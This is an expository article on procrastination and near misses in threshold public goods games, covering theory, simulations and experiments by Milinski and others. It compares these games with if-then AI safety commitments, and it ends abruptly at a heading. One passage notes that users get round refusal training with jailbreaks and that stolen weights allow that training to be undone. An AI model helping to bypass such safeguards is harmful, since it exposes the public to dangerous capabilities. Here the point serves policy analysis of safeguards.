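# Procrastination in threshold public goods games and the timing of if-then AI safety commitments

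## Threshold games and if-then commitments explained

A threshold public goods game is an experiment in which the members of a group each decide how much of their own money to pay towards a fixed sum, and all of them benefit only if the payments reach it. Researchers use these games to study how groups deal with shared dangers such as climate change. An if-then commitment is a promise, usually from an AI company, that if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, then certain safeguards will be in place. AI companies made the first such commitments in 2023. In both cases, people can delay the effort that would prevent a loss, and those who play the games tend to do so.

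### Public goods and free-riding

A good is public if its supplier cannot keep anyone from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. The open textbook *Public Goods* gives national defence as an example and contrasts it with a slice of pizza, which people can easily buy and sell. An army that defends a city also defends the residents who paid nothing towards it. Each resident therefore has a reason to free-ride by letting the others pay. Contributions need not be money. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also includes cases in which people must refrain from something, such as polluting.

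In a simple example of the temptation to free-ride, four players have £10 each. The experimenter doubles whatever they put into a pot and divides the result equally among all four. A player gets back only 50p for each pound they put in, so paying always loses them money. If all four pay everything, each ends with £20. If three pay everything and one pays nothing, the free-rider ends with £25 and the others with £15. Selfish players would pay nothing and keep their £10.

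In that game every pound does the same amount of good, but many real efforts work differently. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) mentions neighbours who build an emergency levee of sandbags against a flood. A levee lower than the water protects nobody, and sandbags above the water line add nothing. Staying at home is still the easiest choice for each neighbour, but it is safe only if the others will finish the levee without help.

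### The collective-risk dilemma

The collective-risk dilemma turns the levee problem into a game with money. It is a threshold public goods game played over several rounds, in which the shared benefit is avoiding a probable loss. Every player starts with the same endowment. In each round, players choose how much to pay into a common pool, up to a cap, and then see what has come in so far. They never get these payments back. If the pool reaches the target by the end of the game, players keep the money they did not pay in. If it falls short, they lose that money too, with a probability they knew from the start.

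Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had AI language models play the game with typical numbers. Six players start with 40 units each, and each can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round for ten rounds toward a group target of 120. An equal share is therefore 20 units per player, or 2 per round. A player with endowment *e* who has contributed *x* keeps *e* − *x* if the group reaches the target. If the group misses it, the player ends with nothing with probability *p* and otherwise keeps *e* − *x*, for an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)(*e* − *x*).

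Putting numbers into these formulas gives the average winnings per player, in units, for three group totals:

| Group total | 10% risk of loss | 50% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody pays) | 36 | 20 | 4 |
| 118 (just short) | 18.3 | 10.2 | 2 |
| 120 (on target) | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The group does best to keep its money when the risk is 10%, but does far better to pay when the risk is 90%. The near miss in the middle row is the worst of the three outcomes at every level of risk. The group has spent almost as much as success would have cost and is still unprotected, so its members would have been better off if none of them had paid anything.

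To work out what a self-interested player should do, game theorists usually start by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. In the pot-doubling game, the only equilibrium is that nobody pays. Nobody paying is also an equilibrium in the collective-risk dilemma, because no player can raise the required 120 units alone with only 40. If the risk is high enough, there are other equilibria too.

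Huynh and colleagues prove exactly which outcomes are equilibria for any risk below certainty. A group that overshoots the target is not in equilibrium, because someone could have paid less and the group would still have met the target. A group that pays something but falls short is not in equilibrium either, because anyone who paid would have done better to keep the money. Among groups that pay anything, that leaves those that hit the target exactly. In such a group, a player who withdrew would make the group miss the target and be left with (1 − *p*)*e* on average, so staying in is at least as good as long as the player's payment is no more than *p* × *e*.

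With a 90% risk, the most a player will contribute is 36 units, well above the equal share of 20. With a 30% risk the limit is 12 units, so six players can raise at most 72 of the 120 they need. The two kinds of equilibrium begin to coexist at a 50% risk, where the limit equals the equal share of 20.

So at high risk the game has a good solution, but the trouble is that it has many. Everyone can pay 20, or four players can pay 30 each while two pay nothing. The second arrangement is also an equilibrium at a 90% risk, because each of the four keeps 10 units, more than the 4 they could expect after pulling out. The two free-riders keep all 40. Huynh and colleagues also show that, unless failure means certain loss, whoever pays less than another member of the same group earns more on average, whether the group succeeds or fails. The target therefore changes the problem from getting anyone to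 pay to settling who pays, since everyone may want the group to succeed and still want somebody else to do most of the paying.

The game also raises the question of when to pay. A unit costs the same in the first round as in the last, and the payoffs depend only on the totals, so the basic game offers no direct reward for paying early. Hilbe and colleagues say a player might hold back because they hope others will cover the cost, or because they fear wasting money on a group that will fail anyway. Early payments are still useful because the other players can see them. Hilbe and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that two parties who each hesitate to make a large payment can split it into small ones and test each other's good faith cheaply.

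Waiting is dangerous because payments are capped. Six players who can pay 4 units each can raise at most 24 per round, so they need at least five rounds to reach 120. A group's slack is the most it can still pay minus the amount it still needs. At the start, the slack is 240 − 120 = 120 units. If nobody pays for five rounds, the slack falls to zero, and the group can then succeed only if all six players pay the maximum in every remaining round. If one player pays 2 instead of 4 even once, the group narrowly misses the target.

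### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models. He set out their general form in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a given dangerous ability, then a given set of safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or developing AI if it needs time to get them ready. The term comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues urged the major AI companies to make such commitments as a stopgap until governments finished writing regulations.

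The "if" part is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would be dangerous without extra protection. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire. His main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still also want to use one. The model would remove the obstacle of expertise. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no deep knowledge of the field. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give such a person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

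The "then" part of the example consists of two safeguards:

- The developer may release the model only in a form from which even a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. Training a model to refuse is not enough by itself, because users have found "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get round the refusals.
- The developer must store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so securely that a terrorist would be very unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training.

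A developer that cannot do both should not release such a model, or even store it. Karnofsky expects that in practice this would mean pausing development once a model showed signs of getting close.

Both safeguards take a long time to build, which is typical of the risks for which Karnofsky recommends if-then commitments. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he argues that if quick, cheap measures can deal with a risk, developers can take them as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. If-then commitments are for safeguards that are very costly or need a lot of preparation, sometimes including research not yet done. The lead time, which is the time a developer needs to detect an ability and put safeguards in place, may therefore be long. The safeguards will be late if work on them starts only when a test shows that the model has the ability.

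The primer offers two ways around this. A company can forecast when its models will reach the threshold and staff its security and safety teams to be ready by then. It can also set the trigger, the observation that makes the safeguards due, below the level it fears. Some gap between the two is hard to avoid, because nobody can run the definitive experiment of asking amateurs to build and release a real weapon. Testers instead use easier tasks, such as questions about biology, and a model that does badly on those is presumably far from the threshold. Bengio and colleagues add that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, and conclude that decisions based on such tests need large safety margins.

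### Why supporters prefer a condition to an immediate halt

The first argument for if-then commitments is that they avoid the expense of strong safeguards on models that do not need them. Developers can keep building useful systems while the danger is hypothetical, and they know in advance what they must do if it becomes real. Bengio and colleagues make a similar case for regulation that takes effect automatically at set levels of capability, with strict requirements that apply if AI advances quickly and relax if progress slows.

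The primer also presents the commitment as a political compromise that people can all accept despite disagreeing sharply about how soon dangerous AI will arrive. Those who expect the danger soon can expect important safeguards soon, while those who think it is remote or imaginary can expect the commitment to require little more than some testing.

Karnofsky himself preferred a stronger measure than if-then commitments. He wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if everyone shared his views, the world would immediately pause work on more capable general AI. But he doubted that a coalition for this existed, and he worried that campaigning for a halt would produce only a partial one. For example, a temporary ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve their hardware and algorithms. AI could then advance suddenly when the ban ended. He thought more people might agree that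 certain findings would justify a pause, and they could revise the list of findings later. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies concerned, and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

Some people worried about AI rejected the compromise. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals written before that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, called voluntary commitments insufficient and argued that developers should have to provide positive evidence that their systems are safe. Karnofsky agreed that voluntary promises would probably not keep the risks low and that regulation would have to follow.

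The argument about cost also depends on knowing when the danger has become real, which has proved harder than supporters hoped. In 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the best models probably fell short of his weapons threshold. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, some because they could not rule out that further testing would show a new model to be over a threshold. Anthropic was one of them. Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that nine months later the company could not make a convincing case that the risk was low or that it was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that would come early enough to keep companies from imposing serious risk and late enough to persuade governments to act.

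### Why compare the two

A developer that builds safeguards early is somewhat like a player who pays in the first round. It bears the cost at once, much of the protection goes to others, and rivals that spend less on safety have more to spend on the race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes this as a free-rider problem that leads to too little investment in safety even when everyone recognises the benefit. In both settings, participants can put off a costly effort that has to come before a line is crossed. The likeness may not go very deep. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and evidence is needed to show how far the games apply to real companies. The word "threshold" can also mislead, because in research on the games it often means the sum that the group has to raise, and reaching it makes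 everyone safe. In AI policy it means a level of ability, and a model that reaches it is dangerous unless the safeguards are already there. It is clearer to call the sum the "target" and keep "threshold" for what a model can do.

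## Theory and simulation of why players wait

Winnings in the collective-risk dilemma depend only on the totals, so a player can spread the same sum over the rounds in many ways without changing their winnings. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) counted 19 ways for a player in a four-round game to pay exactly half of their money. In a ten-round game there are 8,953.

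The timing of payments does not affect the equilibria either. Suppose six players each fix a schedule in advance, the schedules add up to exactly the target, and nobody plans to pay more than their expected loss from failure. These schedules form an equilibrium whatever the dates, because moving a payment to another round changes nothing. Everyone paying nothing is also an equilibrium. So the equilibrium analysis gives players no reason to start paying in round 1 rather than round 6, or to pay at all.

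That analysis assumes that players stick to their schedules whatever the others do. Real players can see the pool and respond to it, so the dates start to matter.

### Motives for holding back

One reason to wait is that somebody else may pay. If everyone in a group facing a 90% risk pays 2 units per round, then after five rounds the pool holds 60 and each player has 30 left. If one player then quits, the other five need to add 60 more units, or 12 each, and the cap allows them up to 20 each. They keep 18 each if they cover the gap but can expect only 3 each if they give up, so they should cover it, and the quitter ends with 30.

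The same strategy fails in a group that has paid nothing by round 6 and now needs every player to pay the maximum in each remaining round. If one player refuses, the others can raise only 100, so the group fails and the player who refused can expect 4 units instead of 20. Hilbe and colleagues describe late payment as a form of self-commitment, because players who hold back at the start give up any chance to cover what others fail to pay, and the others know it.

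Money already paid weakens a player's position in another way. If one more payment would decide whether the group succeeds, a player should be willing to pay up to the risk times the money they still have. At a 50% risk, that is 20 of the original 40 units. But a player who has already paid 10 still has 30 and should be willing to pay up to 15 more, for a total of 25, which is more than anyone would have agreed to at the outset.

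Another reason to wait is fear of wasting money on a group that will fail anyway. Consider a player deciding whether to pay an equal share of 20 units or nothing, who believes that the group will certainly fail without that share. If *p* is the risk and *q* is the chance that the group succeeds with the share, paying is worthwhile when

20*q* + 20(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) ≥ 40(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *q* ≥ (1 − *p*)/*p*. At a 90% risk, the player needs only an 11% chance of success to justify paying. At a 60% risk, they need 67%. Fear of waste should therefore do most harm at intermediate risks, where success is worth having but players need a lot of confidence in each other.

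Players may also wait to learn what sort of group they are in. Waiting carries no penalty while there is still time to reach the target, but if everyone waits, they learn very little about one another.

These motives can look identical because each leads to an empty pool in the early rounds, but they differ in how a player responds to somebody else's payment. Hilbe and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player, two-round game in which each player can pay half of their endowment per round and the target equals one full endowment. A "conditional cooperator" waits in the first round and pays in the second only if the other player has paid. A "wait and see" player also waits, but pays in the second round only if the other has not. Two conditional cooperators miss the target because neither pays first, though an early payment by one would have led the other to pay the rest. Two wait-and-see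 players meet the target in the last round, when both pay. But if one player instead pays half in the first round and then stops, a wait-and-see partner pays nothing and they miss the target.

### How long a group can wait

A group's slack can be written as

*S* = *ncr* + *P* − *T*,

where *n* is the number of players, *c* the cap on each payment, *r* the number of rounds left, *P* the sum already paid and *T* the target. In the game with six players and a cap of 4, the slack falls in each round by the difference between 24, the most the group could have paid, and what it did pay. A group that pays 12 per round uses up its initial slack of 120 only in the last round, while a group that pays nothing uses it up after five.

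The formula counts every player as able and willing to pay. If some never will, the rest must start sooner and pay more:

| Players who never pay | Most the others can pay per round | Latest round to start | Share of each payer | Lowest risk at which that share is worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 6 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 24 | 60% |
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 30 | 75% |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 40 | 100% |

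With three free-riders, the other three would have to give up everything they have, which is never better than taking the risk.

However, the players do not know which row they are in. In round 4, someone who has paid nothing may be a free-rider or may be planning to pay in full from round 6. If everyone waits until round 6 and one player then pays nothing, the pool holds 20 units at the end of the round and the group can add at most 96 more, which leaves it 4 units short of the target. The five willing players would have reached the target by themselves if they had started one round earlier. Waiting until the slack runs out protects players from exploitation only if they are all willing to pay and make no mistakes.

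### Simulated populations that learn to wait

Since so many schedules are equilibria, researchers have used evolutionary simulation to see which ones survive. Abou Chakra and Traulsen gave each simulated player a rule for every round, made up of a cut-off for the pool and two contributions, one for when the pool had reached the cut-off and one for when it had not. Players could contribute 0, 1 or 2 units per round, which keeps the proportions of the game described above. A rule might be to contribute 2 units if the pool was below the cut-off and nothing otherwise. The rules were random at first. Groups of six played many games, and rules that earned more on average left more copies in the next generation, with occasional copying errors.

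At a 10% risk, payments soon dropped to nothing. At high risk, players came to pay half of their endowment on average, and groups met the target more than 80% of the time. The dominant pattern was to pay nothing in the first half of the game and the maximum in every round of the second half. Abou Chakra and Traulsen call this "fair rational" because the players pay an equal share, but as late as they can.

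The cap on contributions per round determined when players started contributing. In a ten-round game with a cap of 1 unit, they had to contribute in every round to meet the target, and they did. With a cap of 5, they started in round nine. In both cases they waited as long as they could while still meeting the target. A lower cap would therefore bring contributions forward, but only by leaving less room to make up for a missed one.

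To find out why late payment won, Abou Chakra and Traulsen filled populations with a single behaviour and measured how long it took for its share to fall below half. At low risk, never paying lasted longest. At high risk, late payment lasted longer than never paying, paying steadily, or paying the full share in the first half. All the equal-share schedules earn the same when everyone follows them, but they differ when copying errors introduce players who pay less. Early payments leave time for others to compensate for these players, who then earn more and spread. In a population of late payers, a player who pays less causes the group to miss the threshold and risks the loss along with everyone else.

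In simulations by Abou Chakra and Traulsen, groups were less likely to reach an uncertain target. They reached a known target 95% of the time, compared with 80% when the target varied randomly and 50% when it varied more. Players who contributed more than their share and players who contributed nothing both became more common.

Hilbe and colleagues found in similar simulations that having more rounds helped, especially at intermediate risks and in larger groups. But at high risk the players still delayed. In the two-player, two-round game, when failure meant certain loss, payments were twice as likely in the second round as in the first. At intermediate risks, by contrast, players who paid early made up most of the population, because conditional cooperators rewarded them by paying in return.

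Early rounds help in the high-risk games even though few players pay in them. Hilbe and colleagues explain that when hardly anyone in a population pays, an early payment can persuade conditional cooperators to join in. Once most players are paying, those who pay later are harder to exploit, so delay spreads, though some early payment persisted even in long games. The early rounds therefore matter most before cooperation has become normal, and average payments in a population that already cooperates understate the value of those rounds.

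### When early payment wins

Changing the standard game can change the preference for late payment. Abou Chakra and Traulsen added interest to the common pool, so that early payments grew. Most payments moved into the first half of the game, but only when the interest was high enough for a player to replace a late payment with a smaller early one. The populations also became less stable, because players lost the protection of paying late and other strategies could invade more easily and disrupt the cooperation.

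Changing when losses can occur has a stronger effect. In the standard game, a loss can occur only at the end, on a date everyone knows. In *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018) simulated games in which a loss could occur in every round, or in one round chosen at random. Each loss took a fraction *α* of a player's remaining wealth, and losses became less likely as the total paid rose.

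With two rounds and a possible loss after each, a player who starts with wealth *W* and pays *c*₁ and then *c*₂ has an expected payoff of

(1 − *αp*₂)[(1 − *αp*₁)(*W* − *c*₁) − *c*₂].

Here *p*₁ is the risk after the first round's payments and *p*₂ the risk after both rounds' payments. A payment in the first round lowers both risks, while a payment in the second lowers only *p*₂. The early payment also costs less on average, because it comes out of money that the player might have lost anyway. If a loss can occur only after the second round, the expression becomes (1 − *αp*₂)(*W* − *c*₁ − *c*₂), and the two payments are interchangeable, as in the standard game.

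Delay can greatly reduce players' expected payoffs. For example, suppose two players have 40 units each and a shared target of 40. At the end of each round in which the target is still unmet, they face a 90% chance of losing everything. If both pay 20 in the first round, each keeps 20 for certain. If both plan to wait until the second round, they will probably have nothing left to pay with, and each can expect to keep only 2 units on average.

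In the simulations, waiting was the winning strategy only when a single loss had a known date and the risk dropped sharply near a particular total contribution. When losses could recur or come at an unpredictable time, the successful players paid substantial amounts in the first round. This held even when losses were partial and when some players were richer than others. Most of these simulations involved pairs playing for up to four rounds, although Abou Chakra and colleagues found similar effects in larger groups. The result also depends on early payments giving immediate protection. An effort that gives no protection until it is complete would have to be completed early to gain the same advantage.

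### Schelling's case for small steps

Waiting resembles a tactic that Schelling described in *An Essay on Bargaining* in 1956. In accident law, the "last clear chance" is the last point at which one party could still have prevented the accident. Schelling noticed that a negotiator can gain by leaving that chance to the other side. If one driver speeds up until they cannot stop, and the other sees this, the other has to yield. Players who wait until they can no longer cover anyone else's share put similar pressure on their group. The danger, on the road and in the game, is that both sides may commit at once.

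In the same essay, Schelling argues for the opposite course, splitting a large payment into small ones. In his example, two parties would each send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Whoever pays first may be cheated, and because both foresee this, they may never agree. If they pay in instalments, each can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks more than one instalment. This also makes the first payment easier, since both can see how much they could gain from a record of trust. In the collective-risk dilemma, a player who pays 2 units per round can discover a free-rider after risking 2 units instead of 20.

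Paying in instalments works only if the parties can see each other's payments and continuing is worth more to them than keeping the next instalment. A selfish party would keep the final instalment, because there is no future cooperation left to protect. The other party, expecting this, would stop one step earlier, and the same reasoning could lead both to pay nothing from the start. A target helps because the last payment completes it, so anyone who withholds that payment risks all their remaining money.

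Yet a target with plenty of slack also creates a problem for Schelling's scheme, which relies on players stopping when someone cheats. In the quitter example above, the other five do better to carry on and cover the gap, so their threat to stop is not believable. Small steps protect players from sinking their money into a hopeless group, but they may still have to pay more than their share in a viable one. Hilbe and colleagues note that if everyone followed Schelling's rule, payments would be even across the rounds. Their simulated players paid more in the early rounds than reasoning backward from the last round predicts, but their behaviour was still closer to that prediction than to even payment.

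Schelling extended the argument to threats. An aid donor's threat to end all assistance over any misuse of funds may not be credible, because ending it would hurt both sides. A threat to cut the aid a little for each small misuse is more credible, and the donor can show early, with little harm to either side, that it is real. Schelling thought it unwise to define the offence by a single critical amount when harm builds up step by step. It may be impossible to specify that amount clearly enough to persuade anyone.

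### Models of gradual contribution

Economists later worked out when a series of partial payments can be an equilibrium. Most of their models have no deadline, but players still have a reason not to wait, because a benefit is worth less to them the later it arrives.

*Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) models two partners who take turns paying towards a project until it is finished, with no refunds. They contribute in small steps and may not complete the project even when its combined benefit to them exceeds its cost. Each partner considers only future costs and benefits when deciding whether to pay, so past payments create no obligation. Admati and Perry compare this with a "subscription game", in which the partners pledge money and pay only if the pledges cover the full cost, and find that the outcome is efficient. The comparison shows that much of the difficulty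 comes from the risk of paying for a project that is never finished. Players in the collective-risk dilemma face the same risk because they get no refunds.

The steps in this model are small partly because Admati and Perry assumed that large payments are disproportionately expensive, just as ten hours of work in one day are more tiring than one hour on each of ten days. Matthews (2011), in *Achievable Outcomes of Dynamic Contribution Games*, points out that this gives the partners a reason to go slowly that is unrelated to trust. If each unit costs the same, the gradual equilibrium still exists, but so does one in which a partner finishes the project in a single step. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel later found that if the partners also value the project differently, each makes only one large payment.

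Players may also need to raise their payments gradually to keep each other honest, which Matthews calls "strategic gradualism". Since nobody can take back a payment, players can punish cheating only by withholding future payments. A player who pays everything at once has nothing left to withhold, but if everyone pays in small steps, each side always has something to lose by cheating. For one class of games, in which the benefit grows smoothly with the total, Matthews proves that the players can come close to their goal almost instantly if they can make payments in very quick succession. The strategy depends on how many chances players have to respond to each other, which waiting months between payments does not increase.

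In a 2000 model by Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews, players can raise money over several rounds that they could not have raised in one, but only if completing the project brings an extra benefit all at once. That jump in benefit makes the last payments worthwhile, and the prospect of it encourages the earlier ones. In an experiment by Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007), having several rounds also raised contributions, but the gain did not appear to depend on a completion benefit.

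More recent theory suggests that a large group may still be slow. *Collaboration between and within groups* (Iaryczower, Oliveros and Parihar, 2026) models a project with two groups of members, who contribute when a random opportunity arises. The finished project benefits everyone in each later period. When the remaining work costs a member less than one period's benefit, that member should finish it immediately, even if a colleague would certainly do so next time. When more work remains, members have more reason to leave it to others. They contribute less at a time, and members of one group may do nothing while the other group continues to contribute. The expected delay grows faster than the size of the project, and some worthwhile projects remain unfinished however patient the members are. The model has no deadline, no extra cost for large contributions and no hidden information, so free-riding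 alone accounts for the delay.

These models support early partial payment under fairly specific assumptions. Players must be able to see each other's progress and respond to it several times, and completion must be worth enough to justify the last payment. In most of the models, delay itself also reduces players' payoffs. The collective-risk dilemma satisfies the other assumptions, but delay doesn't reduce payoffs in it until the slack runs out.

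### How far simulated players resemble people

Evolutionary simulations are good at finding the long-run consequences of a set of rules. They can show, for example, that steady payment is vulnerable to players who pay less, or that changing the date of a loss changes which players prosper. They can do this for thousands of schedules, too many to compare by hand.

However, as Abou Chakra and colleagues explain, the simulated players do not know the structure of the game and cannot reason about it. Each follows a fixed rule, and late payment spreads because late payers earn more over many games. A simulation therefore cannot show whether a real person who delays is greedy, afraid or waiting to see what others do. Its results also depend on settings that researchers choose. For example, Abou Chakra and Traulsen found that more frequent copying errors made groups less likely to reach the target.

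Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, used a simulation closer to observed human behaviour, in a public goods game without a target. Half of the simulated players never paid. The other half followed the rest of the group, but cut their payments sharply after paying more than others and raised them only slightly after paying less. The simulation tested whether a ratchet rule, under which nobody may lower their payment from one round to the next, would help. Without the rule, the average opening payment was 25 units out of 100. With the rule, the group raised more in total than without it only if opening payments averaged more than 10.25. The simulation could not determine how much people would pay at first under the rule, since it might make them cautious, so the researchers ran an experiment to find out.

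Hilbe and colleagues checked their simulation against the first experiment on the collective-risk dilemma, by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in 2008. In both, payments rose towards the end when the risk was high, but the simulated players delayed considerably more than the people did. Hilbe and colleagues suggest several reasons. The simulated players responded only to the total in the pool, whereas people could see what each member had paid in the previous round. People may also feel that they ought to pay a fair amount every round, and they paid a good deal even at a 10% risk, when paying nothing would have been better for everyone. Finally, the people played only once, while the simulated strategies had many generations to adapt, so Hilbe and colleagues expect that people with more practice would wait longer.

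## Laboratory evidence on when groups pay and how closely they fail

Hilbe and colleagues compared their simulated players with the people in the first experiment on the collective-risk dilemma, which Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. Milinski's team divided 180 people into 30 groups of six, which played the standard ten-round game with €40 per player and a group target of €120. The risk of loss was 90% for ten groups, 50% for ten others and 10% for the rest.

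Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one did at 50%, and none did at 10%. The failures at 10% made sense, because a group does best at that risk by keeping its money. At 90%, a group does far better by paying, yet half of the groups failed.

Those five groups raised €112.80 on average, or 94% of the target. The average member had paid €18.80 and had a one-in-ten chance of keeping the remaining €21.20, so their expected payoff was about €2.10. It would have been €4 if nobody had paid anything and €20 if the group had reached the target.

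The average gap was €7.20, or about four €2 payments out of a group's sixty decisions in a game. Any one member would have gained by closing it alone, keeping €14 for certain instead of expecting €2.10. Because of the cap, that member would have had to spread the extra money over at least two rounds.

Near misses like these can arise without procrastination. If all six players chose at random among €0, €2 and €4 in each round, their group would raise €120 on average. It would reach the target slightly more than half the time, and when it failed, it would raise about €109 on average. The real players did not choose at random, because if they had, the groups at 10% risk would have succeeded about as often as the others. But groups that aim for exactly €120 and leave no margin will often fall a little short, whatever their members' motives. The totals alone are therefore weak evidence about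 procrastination, and evidence for it has to come from the individual rounds.

### How much groups delay

Unlike the simulated players, almost all groups in the 2008 experiment began at the fair share of €12 per round. Some players then gave less, and payments of €4 became much more common in the second half. Part of the late rise therefore came from players trying to catch up after a fairly good start.

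A larger experiment gives clearer evidence of delay. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti (2025) ran the same game in pounds with University of Nottingham students, again with a 90% risk. They tested penalties for falling behind and also had 30 control groups play the standard game. On average, the control groups paid less than the fair share of £12 per round until round 8, and at least nine of them missed the target.

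A group can be below the fair share for seven rounds and still have room to reach the target. If it paid £10 a round over those seven, it would need £50 from the last three, or about £17 a round, and could pay up to £24 a round. It would have used some of its slack but still have £22 left.

Some of the lateness may also have come from poor information. Milinski and Innocenti showed players what each member had paid after every round but not the running total. They gave them pen and paper and encouraged them to take notes, but a player who kept no record could easily have misjudged how far behind the group was.

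Groups paid more evenly across rounds when they had more help coordinating. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested warnings about an uncertain target, but ten of its groups knew from the start that they needed $120. These players saw the running total after every round. Before rounds 1 and 6, they also proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, though neither was binding. Payments did not change significantly over the ten rounds, apart from a dip in round 7, and nine of the ten groups reached the target. The tenth fell well short, raising less than $100.

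The loss also differed slightly, because a group that failed lost 90% of its remaining money for certain instead of facing a 90% chance of losing all of it. The average loss is the same, but players could no longer hope to keep everything by luck. Hurlstone and colleagues report that in an earlier, similar game that Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues ran with pledges, all groups with a known target succeeded. Hurlstone and colleagues also report that in a 2011 experiment by Milinski and others, payments were fairly stable in the groups that had only a final target.

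| Groups with a known target | Timing of payments | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues, 90% risk | Fair share at first, then slackening, then more maximum payments | 5 of 10 |
| Milinski and Innocenti, control groups | Below the fair share until round 8 | At most 21 of 30 |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | Roughly even | 9 of 10 |

People delay, but only moderately and not in every experiment. Typical groups pay close to their fair share from the beginning, and none of these experiments found that groups usually hold back until only maximum payments can reach the threshold. The delay seems weakest where players can announce their plans and see the running total. No one has varied those two features separately while keeping the rest of the game the same, so it is unclear which of them helps, or whether the participants simply differed.

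Even a moderate delay can make a group miss the target, because groups rarely plan to pay more than the target requires. If one player skips four payments of €2 and nobody makes them up, the group falls €8 short, which is about the average shortfall among groups that failed in the 2008 experiment.

### Unequal starts and pledges

In the games described so far, all players started with the same amount of money and were free to choose from round 1. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, changed both conditions. They recruited 240 students in Magdeburg, Germany, for 40 groups, all facing a 50% risk, and had a computer make everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In half of the groups, every player paid €2 per round. In the other half, three "poor" players paid €4 per round and entered round 4 with €28,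 while three "rich" players paid nothing and still had €40. Every group had therefore raised €36 by round 4 and was exactly on schedule.

Half of the groups of each kind could also make pledges. After rounds 3 and 7, players announced how much they intended to pay in the remaining rounds, and everyone could see whether the plans added up to €120. Nobody had to keep a pledge. The number of successful groups was:

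| Starting position | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Five groups succeeded without pledges, compared with one of ten at the same risk in 2008. The compulsory early payments may have helped by giving groups a financial reason to reach the target. In the 2008 game, paying nothing and reaching the target were each worth €20 to the average player. After three compulsory payments of €2, which were lost either way, a player could expect €17 if the group stopped paying and €20 if it reached the target. Tavoni and colleagues point out that the compulsory payments may also have made €2 per round look like the normal amount.

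They describe the effect of pledges as dramatic. Across both starting positions, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so the result is promising but not firm. The pledges were informative, since average payments were close to the amounts pledged for the last three rounds. Equal groups pledged an average of €29.60 and paid €30, while unequal groups pledged €32.60 and paid €31.80.

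There was also little sign of a rush at the end. The unequal groups with pledges paid about €72 over the seven free rounds, or roughly €10 per round in rounds 4 to 7 and €10.60 in rounds 8 to 10. In the unequal groups without pledges, payments fell towards the end as players became less willing to pay. They chose €0 about a third more often in the last three rounds than in the three before, and chose €4 about a fifth less often.

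Whether unequal groups succeeded depended largely on the rich players. In the successful groups, the rich paid €3.17 each in round 4, and by the end rich and poor players had each paid about €20. In the failed groups, the rich paid €2.06 each in round 4 and only €12.83 over the whole game. The poor players' total there was €18.17, including the €12 that the computer had paid for them. In a questionnaire afterwards, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more in the free rounds.

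Across all four versions of the game, members of groups that later succeeded paid an average of €1.92 in round 4, the first free round, while members of groups that later failed paid €1.25. That is a difference of about €4 per group, which is trivial next to the €168 that a group could still pay at that point. Early payments may have persuaded others to pay, as Tavoni and colleagues suggest, but the successful groups may also have simply contained more generous people. Milinski and Innocenti found that a player's first-round choice predicted their total for the whole game well, with a correlation of about 0.6 in the control groups. Forcing a reluctant group to pay early might therefore help less than the correlation between early payment and success suggests.

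Many groups in this experiment failed by a wide margin. Six of the eight failed groups with an equal start ended with €70 or less, including the compulsory €36. They seem to have given up early and gambled, which is not foolish at a 50% risk. The failed groups with an unequal start kept trying longer and raised an average of €95.50 without pledges and €88 with them. This left them worse off, because the average player in a group that stopped at €95.50 could expect about €12, compared with €17 if everyone had stopped paying after round 3. Near misses are therefore most typical of groups with a strong reason to succeed, as in the 2008 experiment at a 90% risk.

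### Payments that cannot be taken back

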